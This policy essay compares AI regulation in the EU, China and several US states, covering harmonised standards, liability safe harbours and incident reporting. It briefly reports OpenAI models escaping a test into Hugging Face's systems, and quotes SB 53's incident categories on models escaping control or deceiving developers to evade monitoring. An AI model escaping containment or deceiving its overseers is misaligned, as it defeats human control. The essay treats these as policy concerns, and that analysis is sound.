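A company cannot tell from the words "sufficiently representative" how many CVs from older applicants it needs. *Harmonised standards* are supposed to supply such details. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, then publishes a reference to each standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, as with consumer goods, authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that does not follow the standard has to defend its own reading of the law, and a maker of face recognition software also can't certify its own product.

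The standards are very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. The standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, on quality management, in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation. The standard helps the CV company organise its work but doesn't give it an official test of whether its rankings are fair. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to conformity assessment for companies waiting for the other standards.

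Some of the missing details are political as well as technical. Someone has to decide how large a difference between men's and women's scores is tolerable, and a standards committee is an odd body to decide that. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are made.

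National governments were late too. Gao (2026), in Yicai's *EU AI regulation enters the stage of "substantive enforcement"*, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, a task due the previous August. The omnibus gives both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of them would have applied. The dates now are:

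| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for sexual images made without consent and for child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the listed high-risk uses, including CV screening (originally August 2026) |
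| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

Products already on sale get a further concession. If the company lawfully sells one copy of its CV screener before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without assessment until it makes a significant change. This spares companies from recalling products that were legal at launch, but it also rewards them for launching early and putting off major improvements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

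As of December 2026, the EU's main system of checks before release is law but not yet in operation, so there is no record from which to judge whether it makes hiring software fairer.

### Is the scheme aimed at the right risks?

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but it assigns most systems to a risk level by their intended use. A simple program that ranks applicants for a summer job at an ice cream stand falls into the same category as one that screens thousands of nurses. A system whose use nobody thought to list may be more dangerous than either and face hardly any duties. However, categories usually let a company look up whether the rules apply to it. Estimating risk case by case would be more precise if regulators had good data, but they mostly don't, and companies would dispute every estimate.

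Unlike drug approval, the assessment also leaves out benefits. It checks whether the CV screener meets the Act's requirements, but does not explicitly consider whether it treats applicants better than the recruiter it replaces. The Commission does consider benefits when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list or remove one, but that is little help to the maker of an unusually good product in a category that stays on the list. However, the employer gets most of the benefit from fast screening while the rejected applicant bears the errors, so simply weighing benefits against harms could lead to approval of a system that treats some people badly.

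Critics also say there is little evidence behind the list. The Act contains no figures on how often hiring or exam-marking software harms people, or how this compares with human decisions. It requires the Commission to review the list every year, which could bring in new evidence. Kretschmer and colleagues, who would rely more on liability, also consider the duties on data quality and human oversight badly designed.

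Defenders can answer much of this with *proportionality*, the general principle of EU law that a measure may not go further than its purpose requires. The company running the ice cream stand's software could argue that a few simple tests and a short file are enough. The Act supports that reading in places, since it ties the requirements to a system's intended purpose, allows the exception for systems without significant risk, and scales quality management to the size of the firm. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already uses the principle to interpret what the Act's rules for general-purpose models require of companies.

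The reply is legally sound but less reassuring in practice, because a cautious small firm can't know how much testing an authority will accept as proportionate and may do far too much or give up on the product. Standards could settle this in advance, which is another reason their delay matters. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus gave more time without fixing this because its changes were "more cosmetic than real".

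### General-purpose models

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude come under separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. Any provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to the most capable models if they pose a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Anthropic later chose for its own proposal. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

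The company does not need anyone's permission to release the model. Its duties are set out in more detail in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and evaluates the model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It promises not to go ahead if the risk exceeds its own limit, and sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, at around the time of release. The company itself therefore decides whether to release the model. The Commission's study of the code explains how the company must divide responsibility for this among its staff. Some people own each risk, others support and monitor them, and others oversee the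 work or give assurance that it is sound.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A signatory can point to the code as evidence of compliance, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, and the Commission has not yet asked for any on general-purpose models. A company that does not sign must show that it meets its duties in some other adequate way.

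Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the Act allows an evaluation when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission is investigating systemic risks, but it does not require a provider to wait for one before releasing a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says the Commission can evaluate models before release, which makes the power sound more like licensing than it is.

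The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

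It is less certain whether the Commission can check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. In an open letter in Uuk's newsletter, signatories including the AI researcher Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify things such as computing use and test results. Salvador's proposed agency would have done some of this verification before release.

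### China's filing system

China comes closer to approval regulation, at least for public chatbots. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the public. A company normally has to wait for the regulator to accept its filing before launching. The measures exclude models that a company uses only internally or for research, so they would not address dangers that arise before release.

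A Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes the assessment in far more detail than anything yet available under the AI Act. It lists 31 risks, and the company has to write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. The model must answer a sample of at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The company also needs two further banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model ought to refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample from them. The other contains legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. Staff must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be free of illegal or harmful content.

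The company can run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. It sends the report, the test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Provincial officials review the papers and try out the service, then forward the application to the national office for the final decision. An app that only calls a model already on the list can use a simpler local registration. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has kept growing since.

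Most of the 31 risks concern content. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, and nine are forms of discrimination. Others cover unfair business practices and violations of people's rights, such as privacy. Only two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical advice, which would include the bad answer about jaw pain. None of the tests measures whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or could evade its developer's control. A 2024 technical document, on which the standard builds, urged companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or assist with weapons, but it included no test for these risks.

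China's experience shows that a government can put hundreds of AI services through a standard review before launch without stopping the industry. The review uses questions that are fairly easy to write, and an official can judge the answers by reading them. A model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are unacceptable. A censor may be able to tolerate that failure rate and correct the problems later, but it would be far too high if the questions were about making a pandemic virus.

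## The case for voluntary standards rewarded with legal protection

A liability safe harbour gives legal protection to companies that choose to meet safety standards, whereas the EU and China make their safety requirements compulsory. Supporters expect private bodies to keep such standards more up to date than a government agency could. They also think developers would accept strict rules in return for certainty about their liability, and that the standards would give judges and juries a benchmark of reasonable care. A bill in Ohio sets out this bargain in detail. California considered a similar bill in 2025, but the law it passed in September 2026 gives companies no such protection.

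### Regulatory markets

The idea grew out of a proposal that first appeared in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), starts from two weaknesses in how governments regulate AI. Officials often lack the technical skill to turn a broad aim, such as fairness, into tests that work and stay current. Industry standards bodies have more of that skill, but nobody elected them to decide how much bias or danger the public should accept.

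In their solution, the government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, then apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it. Every AI company in that field must choose a licensed regulator, pay it and follow its rules, but can switch to another. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence. The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because a lenient one should lose its licence.

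Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger that a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing firm. To get a licence, a firm would have to satisfy a panel of experts that its tests gave "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would decide what counted as high confidence, and could raise the standard as attackers found new methods, without waiting for the legislature to change the law.

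Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to improve faster because a firm that invents a cheaper or more reliable test can win customers and attract investors. Government engineers have no such incentive, and governments struggle to hire the best ones. Officials would also oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. However, Hadfield and Clark accept that competition between regulators is hard to sustain if only two or three companies make a given kind of AI. Anthropic's proposed federal rules would cover about five developers, so the argument from competition looks stronger for medical chatbots or hiring software than for frontier models.

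This scheme requires companies to buy regulation and gives them no protection from lawsuits in return, since the safe harbour came later.

### From a requirement to an offer

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version of the scheme. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for private verification of AI and has sponsored legislation for it. A government commission licenses private bodies to set safety standards, and a frontier developer can choose to join one, which then audits it every year. While the developer remains certified, people harmed by its customers' *misuse* of its models cannot sue it in tort. It loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Fathom and several legislatures now call such a body an *independent verification organisation* (IVO).

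Even a careful developer might want this protection, because American courts have not settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model. Ball expects that judges and juries with no expertise in AI will write the first standards, in whatever cases happen to reach them. Most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so guidance would come slowly. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it had injured an American, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, whoever was at fault. A developer may reasonably prefer to pay an auditor and follow known rules.

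Ball also compares AI models to telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks a technology with so many possible uses should get similar treatment. But an AI developer can do much more to prevent misuse than a telephone company can. Ball lists precautions that only the developer can take the main responsibility for, such as watching for illicit requests and making safeguards harder to bypass. The state therefore has good reason to demand something in return for the protection, as his proposal does.

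The man whose chatbot missed his heart attack could still sue under Ball's plan, because he used the chatbot as intended. The bills in Ohio and California also offered protection when the product itself was at fault.

Ball's plan also discourages developers from choosing lenient certifiers. If the government revokes a body's licence, every developer it has certified loses protection at once, so a careful company has a reason to avoid a body known for easy audits. He suggests that a legislature could also weaken the protection. Full protection might apply only to smaller harms, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer might get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. The legislature could instead offer only the presumption for every claim, though Ball thinks some companies would then stay out. Stronger protection attracts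 more developers to the standards but leaves more injured people without compensation.

### How Ohio would license a verifier

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would not require anyone to get an AI system verified. Representative Mathews and four co-sponsors introduced the bill on 11 December 2025, and Maisva's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026), from the following February, records no other step. TechNet, a technology trade group, still called it a proposal in a letter quoted in *SB 813 (McNerney)*, a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

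To become an IVO, an organisation submits a plan to the state's attorney general. The applicant names the risks it wants to verify, defines an acceptable level of each, and explains how it will measure them. For the risk that a medical chatbot fails to recognise an emergency, an IVO could set a target for the share of simulated emergencies in which the chatbot tells the user to call an ambulance. The plan must also cover what developers have to do before and after release, how they will report new dangers, and when they will lose their verification. The applicant also describes its staff, its funding and how it will stay independent.

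The attorney general may grant a licence only if the applicant is independent of the AI industry and every element of its plan is adequate. If the plan deals well with missed emergencies but badly with privacy, the licence covers only missed emergencies. The licence also specifies any part of the market the applicant has limited itself to, such as software for hospitals.

An Ohio IVO can update its tests as soon as it notifies the attorney general. If someone discovered in March that chatbots often mishandle jaw pain, the IVO could start testing for it in April. The attorney general has six months to reject a change, so a weak new test could stay in use for months before anyone stopped it. After a rejection, the IVO has 30 days to revise its plan and consider whether to reassess the systems it has verified. By contrast, Europe's standards organisations took more than three years to produce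 their first standard under the AI Act, though the comparison is a little unfair because European standards must work across a whole continent and many kinds of product.

The IVO must keep monitoring the systems it verifies. It must revoke its verification if a company stops cooperating, breaks its own safety policies or fails to make a correction the IVO ordered. The attorney general must revoke the IVO's licence if its methods become obsolete, or if a system it verified causes "a material harm" of the type it was supposed to prevent. Read literally, this means an IVO could lose its licence if a medical chatbot it verified caused one heart attack, although any such chatbot with a million users will sometimes be wrong. The attorney general may give the IVO a chance to correct the problem first if the public interest requires it, and would probably have to do so often.

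### The injured man in an Ohio court

In an ordinary negligence case, the man has to show that his claim is more likely true than not. His lawyer might prove that the company tested the chatbot on textbook phrases such as "crushing chest pain", but never on the vaguer words that real patients use. He wins if the jury agrees that a careful company would have tested it on those too, and that doing so would have prevented his injury.

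Under H.B. 628, the court would have to presume that the company was not liable if it met three conditions:

- A licensed IVO had verified the chatbot at the time of the injury.
- The injury arose from a risk that the IVO was licensed to verify, and had verified for this chatbot.
- The chatbot fell within the part of the market named in the IVO's licence, if the licence named one.

A company whose IVO had checked only for privacy leaks would not get the presumption in this case. Nor would a company that sold the public a chatbot verified by an IVO licensed only for hospital software. But a company that met all three conditions on the night of the heart attack would apparently keep the presumption even if the IVO lost its licence a week later.

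To defeat the presumption, the man would have to prove two things by *clear and convincing evidence*, a standard between "more likely than not" and the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials. The first is misconduct of a kind that the bill lists:

- intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct
- getting the verification by misleading the IVO
- breaking promises made to the IVO
- failing to meet a condition of the verification
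- failing to tell the IVO about newly discovered risks or other required information
- failing to make a correction that the IVO ordered

The second is that this misconduct was a *proximate cause* of his injury, meaning the two were connected closely enough for the law to hold the company responsible.

Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. The evidence about the missing tests might have won him the negligence case, but it would probably fail here if the IVO had never asked for such tests. He would need something like an internal message showing that staff knew about the problem with jaw pain and hid it from the IVO. He would then have to show, again by clear and convincing evidence, that telling the IVO would have led to a fix before his heart attack.

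The presumption is also wider than one of reasonable care, because it is a presumption against *liability* and the bill does not limit it to negligence claims or to developers. It would therefore probably also apply if the man argued that the chatbot was a defective product, or if he sued a clinic that had offered it to him. It would shift the burden of proof and, in effect, change what counts as wrongdoing from carelessness to the listed kinds of misconduct.

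Supporters could reply that the offer has to be generous to attract companies, and that patients benefit before anyone gets hurt because an outside body tests the chatbot. Patients as a group are better off if those tests prevent more injuries than the fear of lawsuits would have. Even then, the injured man gets nothing, because the chatbot might meet an IVO target of recognising 98% of emergencies and still miss his.

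A compensation fund could help people whose claims the presumption defeats. Ball notes that only about half of the money paid out in American tort litigation reaches the victims, while a federal programme that compensates people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85%. Ohio could require verified companies to pay into a similar fund, but H.B. 628 does not create one.

### California removes the reward

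California's SB 813 started in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March State Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text with a plan, sponsored by Fathom, for the attorney general to designate private bodies that would certify AI systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive versions, traces how the reward for certification shrank:

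| Version | What certification or an audit would do for a company facing a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Give it a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | Nothing stated |
| September 2026 (the law) | Count as relevant evidence, without deciding the case |

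The law firm Pillsbury called the first version of the bill a "certification shield". To use this affirmative defence, a company would have had to prove only that its system was certified at the time of the injury. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, described this as near-total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The staff also feared that companies would avoid investigating the dangers of certified products, because what they learned might later help to prove intent.

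The technology industry and lawyers for injured people both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company can already use its compliance with a good safety standard as evidence of reasonable care. They argued that an injured person should be free to tell the court if the standard was poor. This is a strong reply to the claim that courts need a safe harbour to get a benchmark. Courts need someone to write a credible standard, but the law does not have to make it binding on the jury.

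The California Chamber of Commerce complained about undefined terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm", and both it and TechNet objected that the industry would have too little say in the standards. Their opposition counts against the idea that developers will accept standards in return for legal certainty, because these groups rejected a nearly complete defence. Trade groups do not speak for every developer, though, and a company might see little certainty in a certificate with undefined conditions.

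McNerney agreed in April to replace the defence with a presumption for developers only. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court could set the presumption aside after "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds contrary". Like the "bursting" presumption in federal cases, this would have given the company little protection. In the heart attack case, an expert's testimony that the company had skipped obvious tests might have defeated it. Ohio's bill, introduced seven months later, would give companies far more protection.

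An amendment of 5 January 2026 removed even that, adopted the name IVO, and gave a new state commission the job of designating these bodies. TechNet then objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives", in a letter quoted in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). By June the bill called for the commission to write two levels of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety. The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven-member commission could know enough about every use of AI to do this, and the final version dropped the commission.

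Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is Chapter 179 of that year's statutes and adds sections 8898 to 8898.4 to the Government Code. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs and how they can lose that status. It must also hold working groups on standards, with members including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the result a voluntary framework.

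Under Section 8898.4, nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place under one of the standards the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". That is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do.

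The job of an IVO changed too. In the earlier versions, an IVO certified particular AI systems, but under the law, *IVO* is a status for auditors the state considers competent. The agency must publish a notice that it does not endorse any AI system.

### Immunity for published documents

Illinois's SB 3444 would require much less of developers in exchange for legal protection. Frontier developers that had published certain safety documents would not be liable for catastrophic harm unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. A developer that carelessly overlooked its model's ability to help make a pathogen could therefore owe the victims nothing. OpenAI supported the bill and later disavowed it, while Anthropic opposed it.

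Ball suggested reducing a developer's protection as the harm gets larger, but SB 3444 would grant protection specifically for the largest harms, which most need preventing. Victims would lose little by giving up their claims if the catastrophe would have bankrupted the developer anyway, but a large company could pay for some disasters that meet a legal definition of catastrophe. A state can also get safety documents without granting immunity in return, as California does through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.

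A federal bill from 2025, the RISE Act, also relies on disclosure but has a better justification. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it to protect developers whose AI tools are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Developers would have to publish technical information about their models and explain the known limits to the professionals who use them. The bill would not protect reckless or deliberate misconduct, and professionals would still owe their clients the usual duty of care. If a doctor had relied on the chatbot and sent the man home, the man could sue the doctor, who was in a position to question the advice. The bill would not protect the company when the man consulted the chatbot alone.

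Disclosure makes sense here because someone qualified reads the documents and can act on them. It works less well if the documents are vague, or if the tool reads scans so much better than the doctor that the doctor has no real way to check its results.

Other states have been more cautious. Virginia chose to study the idea, and TechNet describes Connecticut's SB 5 as a pilot programme.

### Is the protection only a reward for paperwork?

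Critics say a safe harbour rewards companies for producing documents and passing audits rather than for preventing harm. A company could complete a checklist and then stop looking for problems, because searching further would bring it no extra protection. The Judiciary Committee's staff made this argument against SB 813, and it applies even more strongly to SB 3444.

Ohio's bill requires an independent verification organization (IVO) to measure results as well as procedures. The legal protection covers only the risks the IVO has verified, so a company has no protection against claims over dangers that nobody checked. A company that finds a new danger and hides it can lose the legal presumption in its favour, and the IVO can withdraw its verification at any time if the company stops meeting the requirements. These conditions give companies a continuing reason to cooperate, which a one-time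 certificate would not.

The scope of the protection then depends on how broadly the licence describes each risk. If the description is "harm from medical advice", the protection covers nearly everything a medical chatbot can do wrong, including mistakes that weren't part of the tests. If it is "failure to recognise a heart attack described as chest pain", the man with the aching jaw can sue in the ordinary way. Companies and their IVOs would both prefer broad wording, because it makes verification worth more. The attorney general would have to insist on descriptions no broader than the tests.

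Withdrawal also doesn't restore the claims of people injured while the verification was in force, although it protects those injured later. This may be tolerable if a chatbot gives bad advice to a few people before the IVO notices. Withdrawal is inadequate if a model helps someone start a pandemic, because a single failure could cause most of the harm.

A legislature could keep most of the incentive while weakening victims' claims less. For example, it could presume reasonable care only if the IVO had tested for the specific fault that caused the injury, and let the injured person rebut that presumption under the ordinary standard of proof. Companies would find this less attractive than Ohio's offer, but it would reward them for the work they had done.

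### What attracts developers without legal protection

California now has to attract companies in other ways. The Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 that trust alone might be enough, because consumers, businesses and government buyers would prefer a certified product. Ball also expects certificates to matter to corporate customers, especially in regulated industries. A hospital choosing between two medical chatbots might well insist on an independent audit to protect itself.

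Fathom has compared IVOs with LEED, a certificate for environmentally friendly buildings, and with the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes American accounting rules. Property developers seek LEED certificates even though these give no immunity from lawsuits, which suggests that reputation can be enough of an incentive. But listed companies follow the accounting rules because federal regulators make them. Reputation works best when the buyer cares about the danger. A hospital cares whether a chatbot misses heart attacks, but most customers of a frontier model have no particular reason to pay extra for protection against its misuse by a terrorist.

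The evidence clause in section 8898.4 offers a second, smaller reason to join. A careful company could show the jury that it had chosen to pay for an audit. But if the auditor had warned that the chatbot mishandled jaw pain and the company had done nothing, the man's lawyer would want the jury to read the report. The companies that most need audits, those that expect bad results, therefore have a reason to avoid them.

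The strongest demand for IVOs may come from other laws that make audits compulsory. The Assembly committee found in July 2026 that California had not yet required independent audits of AI, despite several attempts. Two bills then before the California legislature would have required annual audits of companion chatbots. The Illinois legislature had passed a bill, SB 315, requiring audits of large frontier developers, and a draft federal bill would make such developers hire licensed IVOs. If laws like these spread, California's IVOs would have customers whether or not companies valued the certificate, and the scheme would be close to the compulsory market that Hadfield and Clark first proposed.

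## The case for allowing release and monitoring the results

Supporters of post-market monitoring argue that nobody yet knows enough about AI to judge most systems before release, that developers can usually correct faults quickly, and that people suffer when a useful product arrives late. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier models along these lines since September 2025, and the federal government has added a voluntary preview of new models. These schemes collect a good deal of information, but most do not give officials the power to halt a dangerous model.

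### What real use reveals

Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A company that runs 1,000 test conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If a million people each use the chatbot once a day, the fault will appear about 100 times a day. Patients will also describe symptoms in ways that no tester thought of, and ask for help with things the company never planned for. A company that studies users' complaints can find the fault and correct it for every user at once, whereas a drug company can't change tablets that people have already taken.

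Legislators can also learn from AI in use. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": rules written too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed to serious risks. They propose making companies produce evidence now, so that later rules can be based on it. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The delays to Europe's AI standards support both arguments.

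Monitoring works best for faults that are common enough to form a pattern and small enough to correct. A hundred bad answers a day is serious, but the company can act after the first few. If a model helps one user in ten million to start a pandemic, monitoring will reveal it too late to prevent the harm. The case for monitoring is therefore strong for most AI products and weakest for frontier models. American states have applied this approach to frontier models.

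### The cost of waiting

Critics who argue that approval costs lives through delay usually take their evidence from medicines. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites beta blockers, now a common treatment for high blood pressure. The FDA first approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. According to the article, the agency approved the drug for high blood pressure and for angina, pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, only in 1978.

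The article cites experts who estimate that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year, and that FDA delays in general cause tens of thousands per decade. It doesn't explain how they reached these figures, and the two seem hard to reconcile, because thousands of deaths a year from beta-blocker delays alone would already add up to tens of thousands per decade. But even a much lower estimate would mean that many people died because they couldn't get a drug that already existed.

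In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the wider effect of the 1962 law that made companies prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. But the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries, so the law may not have caused the whole decline.

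Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious. An official who approves a drug that kills people will face hearings and bad press. If the official delays a drug that would have saved the same number, hardly anyone can name the victims, whom the article calls an "invisible graveyard". An AI agency would face the same pressure. The public would hear about an approved chatbot that missed a heart attack, but not about a woman who died because no chatbot was there to tell her to call an ambulance.

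Defenders of drug approval, including Carpenter, reply that it also creates trust. Patients can't judge a drug by looking at it, and if dangerous or useless drugs were common, they might avoid good ones as well. Similarly, a hospital might start using medical chatbots sooner if a regulator had checked them. Defenders add that the extra testing gives doctors better information. After 1962 the FDA reviewed about 3,400 drugs that it had approved on safety alone, and found roughly 1,000 of them ineffective. Some of the drugs missing from Peltzman's count may therefore have been ineffective too, though he thought this explained little of the decline.

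The harm done by delaying an AI model depends on what people can use in the meantime. A patient with angina in 1970 may have had no good substitute for propranolol, while a hospital waiting for a new model can keep using the previous one. The delay then withholds only the new model's improvement over the old one. That improvement may be small for a chatbot but large for a model that can find security flaws before criminals do.

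The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop and register a typical drug with AI models that "often come and go in just 10-15 months". This comparison exaggerates the problem, since the FDA's own review takes only six to ten months of that time. But even a six-month review would use up about half of such a model's life. Large companies could survive that delay more easily than start-ups or university laboratories. The article also argues that blocking a tool that generates speech could be an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before it is published. It instead proposes voluntary testing, shared information and a rapid response to concrete threats. These measures are weaker than the monitoring laws the states have passed.

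### The parts of a monitoring system

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It contains most of the parts that a monitoring system needs (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, 2025).

Large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which explains how they manage catastrophic risk. It covers ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses what to promise, but the state can fine it if it doesn't keep its promises. It can change its promises if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. This approach uses the company's expertise and keeps the statute short. It also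 rewards vagueness, because a company that promises little is less likely to be fined for breaking a promise.

Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release each new frontier model. A large developer's report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how much outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The developer may black out trade secrets and security details in the published documents, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

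The definition of an incident determines what else the state will hear about. SB 53 lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

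A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Most of these incidents involve people who have already been hurt. If a spy steals a model's weights, the theft isn't reportable until someone dies or is injured. The break-in by OpenAI's models, which escaped a test and got into Hugging Face's systems, may also have fallen outside the definition, unless the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the Act describes. The chatbot that missed a heart attack doesn't qualify, because ordinary bad medical advice is not on the list. A broader definition would give the state more warnings,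 but it might also send a small office more reports of trivial faults than it could handle.

A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Shorter deadlines let officials respond sooner, but the first reports will contain less information, so the law lets companies amend them later.

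Once companies have reported, someone has to investigate. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review companies' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. But the Act doesn't authorise the office to demand documents, question staff or test a model. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but the text of the Act supports its criticism.

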